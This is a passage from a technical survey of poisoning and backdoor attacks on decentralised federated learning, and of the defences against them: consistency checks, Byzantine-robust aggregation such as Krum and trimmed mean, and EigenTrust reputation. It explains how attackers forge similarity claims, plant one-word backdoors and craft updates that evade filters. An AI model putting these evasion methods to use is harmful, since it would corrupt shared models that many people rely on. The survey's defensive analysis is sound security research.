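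Zheng and colleagues tested PAMN on MovieLens-1M, which has about a million film ratings from 6,040 users, and on Amazon Digital Music, which has 169,781 ratings from 16,566 users. Attackers made up 1% of users. The researchers measured the share of users who had a promoted item among their top 20 recommendations, excluding those who had already rated it.

| | MovieLens-1M | Amazon Digital Music |
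|---|---|---|
| Exposure without an attack | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure under the best earlier attack tested | 14.78% | 2.71% |
| Exposure under PAMN | 86.27% | 91.68% |
| Hit rate without an attack | 0.3635 | 0.0126 |
| Hit rate under PAMN | 0.3622 | 0.0124 |

The hit rate measures how good the recommendations are overall, and it barely changed.

If the server had assigned neighbours at random, about 40% of users would have had an attacker among their 50. Exposure was about twice that, so either imitation got the attackers chosen as neighbours more often than chance would have, or honest users passed the promotion on, or both. Exposure stayed low when only 0.2% of users were malicious. At 5%, the recommendations became noticeably worse, which would make the attack easier to detect.

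The attackers had an advantage in this test because they began to misbehave only after the server had assigned the first neighbours, so they did not need false data to win their initial places. PAMN is therefore stronger evidence that attackers can exploit a place among similar peers than that they can use false data to get one.

Zheng and colleagues also built a defence that each user can run alone. It scales down any received gradient that is longer than average. It then stores the gradients and applies only the 10% with the largest values, which delays the attack because the promoted items' gradients start small. In their MovieLens tests, this largely suppressed the promotion with negligible loss of recommendation quality. Clipping gradients to a fixed length was less effective. Taking the median of the neighbours' gradients was effective against the attack but made the recommendations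 much worse, probably because honest users have different tastes.

Clipping limits what each attacker can contribute, but not how many attackers a user has as neighbours. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this about the simple version of clipping. They did not test attackers who knew about the defence and planned around it. The number of attackers matters for ModPair and FedMod because a few forged similarity reports can fill all of a user's neighbour places with attackers.

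### Catching a false claim

A false report is easiest to catch when the receiver already knows the truth. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 moving devices that report which others they are connected to and use these reports to choose training partners. Malicious devices listed only one another. A device that had just received a message from one of them could tell the list was false because its own name was missing. With 30% of devices malicious, honest devices' trust scores rose to about 0.986 within 50 rounds, while malicious devices' scores fell to 0.012.

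That near-perfect separation depends on a lie that contradicts itself in every round. A more careful attacker would list the devices it had contacted and lie about the rest. Catching the liars also did not always make sharing worthwhile. On one dataset, with 40–60% of devices malicious, honest devices reached an accuracy of 0.880–0.907 with the system and 0.919–0.922 training alone. Vaishnav and colleagues nevertheless describe the system as matching or beating solo training throughout.

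A server can't check a similarity claim directly, because it doesn't know what data the other server has, but it can compare the claim with how the other server's model behaves. *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents TPFed, a system that includes such a check.

Each TPFed peer publishes a locality-sensitive hash of its model, a short string of bits computed so that similar models usually get similar strings. The peers post these on a blockchain, a shared public record, so a peer can't show different hashes to different receivers. The receiver counts the positions in which a candidate's hash differs from its own and gives the candidate the weight

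w = s · exp(−γd)

where d is the number of differing positions, s measures how often other peers rank the candidate among the best, and γ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An attacker that copies the victim's hash has d = 0 and so loses no weight. TPFed peers take most of their partners from the top of this ranking and draw a few at random to give newcomers a chance.

TPFed peers don't send whole models. The receiver sends each partner examples from a public reference dataset, and the partner returns its model's scores for each possible answer. The receiver learns from these answers and also uses them to check the hash. The partner passes if

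|d / L − φ(D)| ≤ τ

where L is the length of the hash, D measures how far the answers diverge, φ rescales this to match the first term, and τ is the tolerance.

Suppose hashes are 100 bits long and the tolerance is 0.10. An honest partner's hash differs from the receiver's in 20 places, a distance of 0.20, and its rescaled divergence is 0.25. The gap is 0.05, so the partner passes. An attacker that has copied the receiver's hash exactly has a distance of 0, but its answers give a divergence of 0.40. The gap is 0.40, so it fails. The receiver ignores the attacker's answers and blacklists it for a fixed number of rounds. The blacklist is local, so other peers have to catch the attacker themselves. A partner that passes still loses weight if its answers on the reference data are wrong.

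The printed formula appears to contain a mistake. It measures how far the partner's answers are from the correct labels, which would test accuracy rather than similarity. The check needs to compare the two models' answers, as Li and colleagues describe elsewhere.

In one test, attackers began forging hashes in round 50. Systems without the check lost accuracy sharply, while TPFed stayed stable. In a separate test, 20%, 40% or 60% of peers periodically replaced their models with random ones. TPFed was largely unaffected at 20% and 40% and fluctuated moderately at 60%. ProxyFL, an earlier decentralised system, lost noticeably more accuracy as the share grew. Random models are easy to spot, though, because they give bad answers to almost everything.

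The exchange of answers also helped ordinary learning. Removing it, which also removed the check, lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points across four datasets. The design also tolerated fairly poor reference data. Accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points when 60% of peers had partly corrupted reference data.

### Good answers on the reference data

A model can pass TPFed's check and still behave badly on other inputs. Li and colleagues randomly alter the examples, for instance by cropping images or adding noise, to try to prevent attackers from memorising the reference answers. They argue that an attacker who still answers well is in effect contributing honestly.

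That argument is fairly convincing for TPFed, where a receiver learns only from a partner's answers to its own questions. It doesn't carry over to ModPair or FedMod, whose servers take the whole model. A model with a backdoor can classify every reference post correctly and still pass any post containing the attacker's secret word. Random changes to the reference posts are very unlikely to produce that word.

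ModPair would let an attacker make the claimed similarity true. Since every server publishes its model, the attacker can download the victim's model, add a one-word backdoor and offer it back. If the attacker also copies the victim's vector, the claimed similarity would match the model's behaviour almost perfectly. A consistency check therefore mainly catches attackers who copy the similarity data but not the model.

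The tolerance is another weakness. TPFed peers may update their published hashes only every few rounds to save on blockchain fees, so an honest peer's model can change after its last hash. The receiver will blacklist honest peers if the tolerance is too tight, and accept models that differ from their hashes in ways that matter if it is too loose. The system also assumes that all models start from the same initial parameters, because otherwise two networks could give the same answers and still have very different hashes.

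A receiver can also ignore claims and choose by observed behaviour. In *SAGE* (2026), a peer first probes its neighbours, and only the one it selects sends a model. Forged vectors don't affect this kind of selection, but a malicious model that behaves well when probed can still be selected.

### When the resemblance is real

Attackers whose data really resemble their victims' may be more dangerous than those who only claim a resemblance. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) measured how backdoor success varied with similarity on handwritten characters. Among the honest participants, the 1% whose data were closest to the attackers' had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to them, and the backdoor worked on their models 98.49% of the time. In the least similar half, the similarity was 0.85 and the success rate 31.60%. Participants in that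 study did not choose partners by similarity. If they had, attackers with matching data would have been sent to the servers on which their backdoors work best.

Measuring similarity directly does not prevent crowding out either. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025) simulates a market in which a central broker buys model updates from ten sellers, three of them malicious. No such market yet operates at scale. MartFL, one of the filters tested, groups similar updates and favours the main group. It compares the updates themselves, so the sellers have no separate description to forge.

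The malicious sellers estimated the centre of the honest updates and submitted three nearly identical updates close to it. This pulled the group's centre towards them and made the more varied honest updates look like outliers. MartFL accepted the malicious updates 80% of the time, and 98% of the time when the attackers knew the centre exactly. In the benchmark's ordinary backdoor test on the same image data, it accepted malicious sellers' updates 42% of the time and honest sellers' updates 62.5% of the time.

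Even an attacker working alone could learn what the filter accepted by varying its updates and watching which ones the broker bought. Its acceptance rate reached about 60% after 11 to 20 rounds. A ModPair attacker would find this easier because it can read the victim's vector directly.

Observed similarity can also be uninformative early in training, before models have had time to diverge. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025) compared methods that group participants with similar data, in tests where some participants' images contained a backdoor pattern but nobody forged similarity. Several methods eventually separated the participants with backdoored images, but not at the start, and the other participants' models became somewhat sensitive to the pattern.

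False reports do less damage when a system keeps measuring behaviour after selection. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tested attackers who understated their models' errors to gain influence. There were 200 participants, 40% of them malicious, and a central server adjusted each one's weight during training. The attackers' average weight still fell to almost zero by about round 28, compared with round 22 when they reported their errors truthfully. It fell because their updates kept diverging visibly from the rest, which a careful backdoor's updates need not do.

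Stricter similarity rules can also hurt honest participants who protect their users' privacy. Song and colleagues had honest sellers add random noise to their updates to prevent anyone from reconstructing the underlying data. At the strongest noise setting, MartFL's acceptance of honest sellers fell from 64% to 37%, while its acceptance of malicious sellers, who added no noise, rose from about 42% to 67%. A ModPair server that added noise to its word vector for the same reason would probably also lose places to exact copies.

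## Testing received models and limiting their influence

A receiver can defend itself without information from other peers. It can test a model on posts it has labelled itself, and it can combine models using a rule that limits each model's influence.

### Testing on the receiver's own posts

Take a server with 128 labelled posts, the number each FedMod server had. It runs the received model on them and counts the mistakes. If the model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the accuracy measured on n posts is

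√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 128, the standard error is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A model that is right on 80% of all posts will usually score between 73% and 87%, so the server can't reliably distinguish it from one that is right on 77%.

A random sample of 128 labelled posts is enough to expose crude sabotage. If a correctly trained model would be right on 80% of posts, the same model trained on flipped labels would be right on about 20%. A model that labels everything harmless would still have high overall accuracy, so the administrator has to count mistakes on toxic and harmless posts separately. If toxic posts are as common as on the Pleroma servers, only about 16 of the 128 will be toxic, and the standard error on the share of toxic posts caught will be about 10 percentage points. Labelling extra toxic posts, perhaps from users' past reports, would help more than labelling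 a larger random sample.

Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects 1% of posts, a random sample of 128 has a 28% chance (0.99^128) of containing none of them. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 300 posts, or about 3,000 if the fault affects one post in a thousand. Even when the sample includes an affected post, it adds only one mistake to the 26 or so that an honest participant's model with 80% accuracy would make. The model that passes every post about gender and human rights would make only about two extra mistakes in 128. An administrator who can guess the attacker's subject should test that subject directly, since 50 posts about it would make the same fault obvious.

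No number of ordinary posts will reveal a backdoor whose trigger, such as a made-up word, is absent from them.

When a receiver averages models, those with larger parameters have more influence on the result. Scaling up all of a logistic regression's parameters by the same factor leaves its decisions, and so its test score, unchanged. An attacker could therefore train an accurate classifier, add a backdoor, scale up the parameters and still pass the test. The receiver can partly guard against this by testing the average with and without each partner's model, but it also needs to limit the size of each model's parameters.

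### Rules for combining models

Researchers call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", after a classic problem in distributed computing. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single such participant can dictate the result of any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights. The rule for combining contributions therefore has to depend on what the participants send, since choosing different fixed weights doesn't solve the problem.

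ModPair's majority vote is the median of a set of yes-or-no answers, so it is correct as long as more than half of those answers are correct. The rules below work similarly on parameters.

Suppose five servers have trained from the same starting model, and their changes to one parameter are

0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −9.3

The receiver's own change is 1.0, and the last value comes from an attacker. The honest values average 1.075, but including the attacker's value brings the average of all five to −1.0.

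Norm clipping shortens any update that is too long. With a maximum length C, an update g becomes

g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) clips any update longer than C to length C, then applies a second rule. Some other systems discard long updates instead. If C is 2, clipping changes the attacker's −9.3 to −2, and the average is 0.46. Each attacker can contribute at most C divided by the number of participants, so the possible harm grows steadily with the number of attackers, and there is no threshold at which clipping suddenly fails. Clipping does not change an update that has a normal length but points the wrong way.

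Centred clipping measures length from a reference point instead of from zero. The receiver could use its own change, 1.0, as that point and limit every other value to within 0.5 of it. The attacker's value then counts as 0.5, and the average is 0.96.

The trimmed mean works on one parameter at a time. The receiver sorts the values, removes the same number from each end and averages the rest. Removing one from each end here leaves 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, with an average of 0.97. The attacker still has some effect, because the receiver removes an honest 1.4 along with the attacker's low value. The receiver has to remove at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, which works only if fewer than half the participants are attackers. The coordinate-wise median is the extreme case, keeping only the middle value (or the average of the middle two).

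*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* analysed how large such errors get when honest participants' data are alike. In that 2018 paper, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where α is the attackers' share, m is the number of participants and n is the number of training examples each one has. More participants shrink only the second term. The first shrinks only as each participant gets more data, which is bad news for a network of servers with 128 labelled posts each.

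Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. With n updates, of which the receiver expects at most f to be malicious, it works as follows:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 others closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The total is the update's score.
3. Keep the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

In the example, n = 5 and f = 1, so Krum scores each value by its two nearest neighbours. The closest values to 1.0 are 1.1 and 0.8, so its score is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The scores of 1.1, 0.8 and 1.4 are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.25, and the attacker's is about 208. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

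Krum keeps only one update and discards the other honest ones, so Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, the result is 1.075, which equals the honest average. Practitioners have preferred Multi-Krum to Krum for years, but no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). Their bound on its error is tightest when m is n − f, the number of participants presumed honest.

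| Rule | Result in the example | Attackers it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.00 | None |
| Clipping to length 2 | 0.46 | No threshold; harm grows with their number |
| Centred clipping, radius 0.5 | 0.96 | Fewer than half, with a suitable radius |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 0.97 | As many as it removes from each end |
| Median | 1.00 | Fewer than half |
| Krum | 1.00 | f attackers among at least 2f + 3 updates |
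| Multi-Krum, averaging four | 1.08 | One here; in general fewer than half, if it averages at most n − f updates |

"Tolerate" here means that the error has a limit, though that limit may be large. Bareilles and colleagues also show that no rule of this kind can guarantee anything once half of the participants are malicious.

These conditions are hard for small groups to meet. Krum needs five models to guarantee protection against one attacker, but a FedMod server averages only three. With three models and one expected attacker, Krum has no neighbours to compare. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports similar limits with four participants, where the trimmed mean and the median were the same calculation. A FedMod server could use the median of its own value and its two partners' values. This would protect against an attacker in one partner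 place, but not against one who has filled both by copying hashtags. With ten partners, Krum's condition would allow four attackers among the eleven models.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

The rules so far work only if honest participants are in the majority, or at least if attackers are few. FLTrust, a defence from 2021, instead depends on data that the receiver trusts. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) describes how it works. The coordinator collects a small clean dataset and trains on it in each round to produce a reference update. It weights each received update by its cosine similarity to the reference, or by zero if the similarity is negative. It also adjusts the updates' lengths, so that an attacker gains nothing by enlarging one, and then takes the weighted average.

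Testing received models against clean data held by the coordinator could in principle work even when most participants are malicious. But *FLAIR*, by Sharma, Chen and colleagues, reports that FLTrust and two other defences failed when 20–30% of participants were malicious and used an attack designed to push the model away from its correct course. The paper also argues that a coordinator has no realistic way to collect clean data when participants' data differ so much.

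That objection is weaker for servers that share models directly. A coordinator needs data that represent everybody, whereas a Mastodon server only needs posts that represent itself, labelled by its own rules. The difficulty is getting enough of them. The direction of an update trained on 128 posts is rather uncertain, so some honest updates will seem to disagree with it by chance.

### When the outlier is honest

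Most of these rules treat distance from the other updates as a sign of malice, so they can mistake an honest server with unusual data for a malicious one. In the ModPair study, Bin Zia and colleagues classed 93.4% of the posts on an adult-themed server as sex-related, against an average of 1.4% on the other servers. That difference largely explains why this honest server's model scored 0.95 on its own server but averaged only 0.69 on the others.

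A parameter might set how strongly a sexual word counts towards "toxic". Four ordinary servers propose 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and an adult-themed server proposes −2. A trimmed mean always removes the −2. If an attacker replaces one of the ordinary servers and proposes 0.9, the trimmed mean keeps that value. Dropping the −2 may be right for the ordinary servers, but it would be a mistake for another adult-themed server, because it would discard the one model that suits its users.

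Krum's original proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that honest updates are random draws from the same distribution. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) notes that a successor to Krum, which repeatedly removes outliers, still rejects legitimate updates from participants with unusual data.

The theory puts a number on the problem. Researchers call a rule robust if, for some constant κ,

‖R − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|G|) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

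Here R is the rule's output, G is the set of honest participants, xᵢ is the update from honest participant i, and x̄ is the honest average. The expression after κ measures how much the honest updates differ from one another. If they are identical, the error is zero. If they are three times as far apart, the permitted squared error grows ninefold, even with the same number of attackers.

Bareilles and colleagues prove that no rule can have a κ below f / (n − 2f). This minimum is 1/3 with one attacker among five participants, and 2 with two attackers. Longer training doesn't remove the error either. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower limit on the final error, proportional to the attackers' share multiplied by a measure of how much honest participants differ.

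Their experiments show that a rule can fail abruptly as participants' data becomes more uneven. Twenty participants learned to recognise handwritten digits. Six of them (30%) were malicious, a share that both the trimmed mean and the median tolerate in theory. The researchers made the participants' collections uneven by sorting some of the images by digit before handing them out. When they raised the sorted portion from 50% to 70%, the trimmed mean's accuracy under the two most damaging attacks fell from 83% and 75% to 10% and 15%, hardly better than guessing. The median's accuracy fell from 87% to 9% under one of those attacks.

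Centred clipping also did badly. Wang, Sheng and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to another known rule, the Huber aggregator, and that both can tolerate any share of attackers below half if the radius is right. Yet under one attack the Huber aggregator's accuracy was about 10% in every reported setting, including one with only five attackers. According to them, an outlier still affects the result after clipping, and the effect adds up from round to round. Their own rule ignores updates outside the radius and kept accuracy at 92% or above under all six attacks with 70% of the images sorted. This was the accuracy of one shared model, so it doesn't show whether the rule would serve a participant whose needs differ from everyone else's.

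Mixing updates before applying a rule makes honest ones look more alike. One method, bucketing, sorts updates into random groups and applies the rule to each group's average. With groups of two, one attacker can spoil a whole group, so a rule that tolerates just under half of the updates coming from attackers may tolerate only a quarter. In the digit experiments, rules with bucketing failed with more than four attackers among 20, while the same rules without it still worked with six. Another method replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours. It helped when the data were moderately uneven but failed when more than 80% of the images were sorted, probably because the neighbours then included attackers' updates.

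Newer rules limit the damage from attacks better than older ones, but they don't eliminate it. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, the method that adjusts participants' weights reached 70.5% accuracy on small colour photographs when 40% of participants flipped labels and the data were moderately uneven, compared with 62.2% for the best older rule, which combines Krum with trimming. Under a different attack with more uneven data, the new method's lead shrank to about three points (59.4% against 56.2%), and the centred-clipping variants failed to converge.

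### Collaborating less

Given these limits, a server may do better by relying less on others. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, worked out how much less. Each participant combines its own estimate with a robust average of everyone's:

(1 − λ) · own + λ · robust average

At λ = 0 it works alone, and at λ = 1 it collaborates fully. For the simple task of estimating an average, and with many honest participants, the value that minimises their bound on the error is approximately

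λ* = A / [(1 + κ)A + D + κS]

A is the error in the participant's own estimate caused by its limited data. D is the squared distance between the participant's true value and the honest participants' average, S is the honest participants' spread, and κ is the constant from the definition of robustness.

With A = 1 and κ = 1/3, λ* is 0.75 if all honest participants have the same true value, since D and S are then zero. If D and S are both 1, λ* falls to 0.38. For an unusual participant with D = 9, it is only 0.09, so that participant should rely almost entirely on its own data. Having more attackers also lowers λ*. With D and S both 1, raising κ from 1/3 to 2 cuts it from 0.38 to 0.17. FedMod, by contrast, gives the two partners two-thirds of the average in every case.

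For classifiers, Allouah and colleagues derive a rougher formula that leads to the same conclusion. The receiver should train alone, even without attackers, if the other participants' data differ from its own by more than the uncertainty left by its small sample. Otherwise, the best λ falls as attackers become more common and honest updates vary more.

The experiments mostly support this. With 20 participants, nine of them malicious, full collaboration under a robust rule gave less than 50% accuracy on participants' own test data. With three or six attackers and little local data, partial collaboration (λ strictly between 0 and 1) gave the best results. In a simulation where 600 participants, 150 of them malicious, estimated averages, the right mixture halved the error of working alone.

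The experiments chose the mixture, set by λ, with hindsight. A server would have to test several values on its own labelled posts, and with 128 posts the differences in performance could easily be smaller than the sampling error. It might be sensible to start with a low λ and raise it only if performance clearly improves.

Another approach is to collaborate only with similar participants, judged by what their data do to the receiver's model. In *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, Werner, He and colleagues (2023) have each participant send its current model to the others, which return the changes their own data would make to it. The receiver then averages the changes closest to its own. It regroups in every round, so an early mistake can be corrected later. Werner and colleagues prove that the error due to attackers in the grouping step grows smoothly with the attackers'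 share, but the proof requires that share to be small compared with the share of participants who resemble the receiver. It therefore allows far fewer attackers when 5% of the network resembles the receiver than when half does. At 5%, a modest number of attackers could outnumber the receiver's honest partners.

### Harmful updates that look similar

Length, distance and angle each reduce an update to a single number, and many different updates share the same number. Suppose the receiver's trusted update is (5, 0, 0). An honest peer sends (4, 3, 0) and an attacker sends (4, −3, 0). Both updates have length 5, a distance of about 3.2 from the trusted update, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, so no threshold on any of the three measures can separate them. If the second parameter is the weight on a racial slur, the honest update makes the classifier stricter about the word, while the attacker's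 makes it more lenient.

A real model has thousands or billions of parameters, which gives an attacker far more ways to do harm while passing similarity tests. Wang, Hu and Zou found that a single malicious participant could construct updates that passed such tests and still seriously damaged the shared model, across seven datasets and eight defences. They suggest measuring similarity on a randomly chosen subset of parameters, so that the attacker can't know in advance which parameters must look normal. This worked against their own attack, but it seems less suited to a backdoor that depends on one word's weight, since a small random subset will usually miss that parameter.

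Several attackers can also work together. Sharma and colleagues describe an attack on Krum in which malicious participants send nearly identical updates, so that each has close neighbours and therefore the low score that Krum favours. The attackers shrink the updates until they calculate that Krum would choose one, and the receiver using Krum then discards the honest updates.

### A noisy verdict on each exchange

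Any of these tests can produce a rating. For example, a receiver might mark an exchange "good" if the model scored well on the receiver's own labelled posts, or if the update was not trimmed. In *Improving Federated Learning Security with Trust Evaluation to Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Patel, Chuprov and colleagues (2024) use an update's distance from the largest group of updates to adjust a running trust score.

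The rating will often be wrong. A server that tests models on 128 posts and rejects those scoring below 73% will reject an honest model with a true accuracy of 80% about 2% of the time. It will also accept a poor model with a true accuracy of 70% just under a quarter of the time. Repeated exchanges can average out these errors only if the server tests on fresh posts, because reusing the same 128 posts repeats the same sampling error.

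Other errors recur each time the server repeats the test. A distance test will keep giving the adult-themed server a low rating, and a test on ordinary posts will keep passing a well-made backdoor. A reputation system that collects these ratings would reinforce both errors.

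## How EigenTrust turns ratings into trust scores

A server that relies only on its own tests usually discovers a malicious peer after the peer has already harmed it. A reputation system lets servers warn each other by sharing their experiences. EigenTrust was designed for networks where peers exchanged songs rather than models, and anyone who listened to a file could usually tell whether it was good.

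### Rating peers instead of files

In the early 2000s, people used networks such as Gnutella and KaZaA to search one another's computers and download files directly. Anyone could join, including malicious peers, who answered almost every search with decoy files that didn't work or didn't match their names.

*Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, by Liang, Kumar and colleagues, describes companies such as Overpeer, which worked with record labels to flood file-sharing networks with damaged copies of new songs. A popular technique was to insert tens of seconds of white noise in the middle of a song. When Liang and colleagues crawled KaZaA in 2004, more than half the copies of many recent hits were unusable, although some of these came from users' own mistakes. Honest peers often helped spread bad files by leaving them in their shared folders, where others downloaded them. Honest peers also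 help spread backdoors in averaged models.

One response was to identify the bad files. *EigenRep* (2003), an early draft of the EigenTrust paper, names KaZaA as a network that tried this, but Liang and colleagues found that KaZaA's file ratings were ineffective. The published version, *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003), argues for identifying bad peers instead, because a malicious peer can produce a virtually unlimited number of bad files. KaZaA recognised a file by a hash of its entire contents, so changing one byte created a file that nobody had rated. An attacker can likewise create a new model file by altering one parameter.

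The auction site eBay already scored its participants by adding up the ratings each had received over the previous six months. It stored the totals centrally, which a network without a central server couldn't do. Earlier decentralised systems either collected opinions from only a few peers or queried every peer at each search, which congested the network. Kamvar and colleagues wanted a score that reflected every peer's experience without requiring so many messages. They also wanted it to withstand groups of colluding peers and to give peers with bad reputations no reason to rejoin as newcomers.

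The result has lasted. IW3C2, the committee behind the conference where the paper appeared, gave it a Test of Time award in 2019.

### From exchanges to local trust

After each download, peer i marks the exchange with peer j as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Its raw rating of j is the difference between the two counts:

sᵢⱼ = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

Peer i then sets any negative total to zero and divides by the sum of what remains:

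cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0)

Suppose a peer's totals for three others are 6, 2 and −5, and it has never dealt with a fourth. Negative totals count as zero, and each positive total is divided by their sum, 8, so its local trust in the four is 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The division gives each peer exactly one unit of trust to hand out, so a malicious peer can't outweigh everyone else's ratings by giving an accomplice a rating of a million.

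This step discards information. A peer that sent five more bad files than good ones gets the same zero as a stranger. The values are also relative. If a peer gives two others 0.5 each, they may both be excellent or both mediocre. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge both problems but accept them because the division reduces the computation needed later.

The subtraction also discards the proportion of exchanges that were good. A peer with 60 good exchanges and 40 bad ones gets a total of 20, the same as a peer with 20 good exchanges and none bad. This favours busy peers over reliable ones. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) divides the difference by the number of exchanges when each counts equally, which gives these two peers about 0.2 and 1. But that formula treats one good exchange almost like a hundred, so a peer can get a seemingly perfect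 rating from very little evidence.

### Asking friends of friends

A peer has dealt with only a few others, so it asks those it trusts for their opinions and weights each opinion by its trust in the source:

tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ cⱼₖ

Here tᵢₖ is peer i's second-hand trust in peer k. If i gives j a trust of 0.75 and j gives k a trust of 0.4, the route through j adds 0.3 to tᵢₖ. Peer i can then ask its friends' friends, and so on. C is the matrix of all the cᵢⱼ, with one row for each peer giving trust. Each further round of asking multiplies the list of trust values by Cᵀ, which is C with its rows and columns swapped.

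If the ratings link all the peers and don't make trust circulate in a fixed cycle, every peer eventually arrives at the same list t, whatever its own opinions were at the start. One more multiplication leaves that list unchanged:

t = Cᵀt

A list with this property is an eigenvector of the matrix, which gives the algorithm its name. Each entry of t is a peer's global trust, and the entries add up to 1.

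The calculation assumes that a peer that provides good files will also give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues call this likely, but a malicious peer could provide good files to make its ratings count.

### The pull towards pre-trusted peers

Colluding peers can break the basic version by giving all their trust to one another. Trust that reaches the group never leaves it. EigenTrust therefore returns some trust in every round to pre-trusted peers, which the network assumes are honest from the start:

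t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

The list p says how the network divides this prior trust. With three equally trusted peers, each has an entry of 1/3 and everyone else has 0. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that returns to them in each round. For a single peer i among n peers, the formula is

tᵢ = (1 − a)(c₁ᵢt₁ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + apᵢ

Kamvar and colleagues also explain the scores as a random walk, like the one behind PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages. A walker visits peers one after another. At each step, the walker jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability a, and otherwise moves from the current peer i to peer j with probability cᵢⱼ. A peer's global trust is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. A colluding group can keep the walker among its members for a while, but when a is 0.2, the next jump to a pre-trusted peer comes after five steps on average.

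The list p has two other uses. The calculation starts from p, which generally makes the scores settle faster when malicious peers are present. A peer with no positive ratings to give uses p in place of its own ratings, so it trusts the pre-trusted peers by default.

### An example with four peers

An example network has a pre-trusted peer P, an honest peer H and two malicious peers, M1 and M2. P trusts only H. H has rated four exchanges with P as good and one with M1, whose bad file it mistook for a good one, so it assigns trust of 0.8 to P and 0.2 to M1. M1 and M2 trust only each other.

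With a = 0 and all the trust starting at P, the trust moves to H in the first round. In the second, 80% returns to P and 20% goes to M1. Each time the remaining trust passes through H, another fifth of it goes to M1 and never returns. After 20 rounds, P and H have about 11% between them. Eventually M1 and M2 have nearly all the trust and pass it back and forth, so the scores never settle.

With a = 0.2, they do settle:

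| Round | P | H | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.712 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.302 | 0.570 | 0.026 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.431 | 0.316 | 0.173 | 0.080 |
| Final | 0.410 | 0.328 | 0.146 | 0.117 |

M1's final score, for example, comes from H's 20% and all of M2's trust:

0.8 × (0.2 × 0.328 + 0.117) = 0.146

The honest peers now rank above the malicious ones, but M1 and M2 together still have 26% of the total trust. M2 has a trust score of 0.117 even though no honest peer has dealt with it.

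Suppose P now downloads ten bad files from M1. P's total for M1 falls to −10, which EigenTrust counts as zero. It was already zero, so none of the scores changes. M1 would lose its score only if H took back its good rating.

H doesn't lose anything for having vouched for M1 either. Wu and Konstantinidis list this lack of accountability among the weaknesses of EigenTrust and similar systems. In RepuLink, their alternative, peers can explicitly endorse one another. If an endorsed peer gets bad feedback, the system lowers its endorsers' scores and, by a smaller amount, the scores of the peers who endorsed those endorsers. In tests on real-world datasets, RepuLink outperformed five other trust models. Such penalties would give H a reason to be careful about whom it vouches for, but they would also lower its score for an honest mistake.

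### How strong the pull should be

In the example, the malicious peers' combined score follows from the trust that leaks to them. If L is the amount that honest peers hand over in a round, before the multiplication by 1 − a, the group's total is

B = ((1 − a) / a) × L

Here L is 0.2 × 0.328 = 0.066 and the multiplier is 4, which gives 0.262. Raising a to 0.5 reduces the multiplier to 1 and the malicious total to about 0.06.

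Kamvar and colleagues say only that a is "some constant less than 1". OpenRank, a current software library that includes an EigenTrust calculation, sets it to 0.5.

A higher value of a makes the scores harder to attack, but also makes them more like the list p and less informative about everyone else. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) analyses the same trade-off in PageRank. If the walker can reach a peer from the pre-trusted peers only through four successive ratings, that peer can score at most (1 − a)⁴, however good it is. This limit is 0.41 when a is 0.2 and 0.06 when a is 0.5.

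Ruderman also proved that, in general, if none of the prior trust goes to malicious peers, their total score can't exceed (1/a − 1) times the score that the honest peers they fooled had before the attack. In the example, H's score without the attack would be 0.444 when a is 0.2, so the limit is 1.78, which guarantees nothing because scores add up to 1. When a is 0.5, the limit is 0.33, which is a guarantee but is much higher than the actual total of 0.06.

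### Choosing the pre-trusted peers

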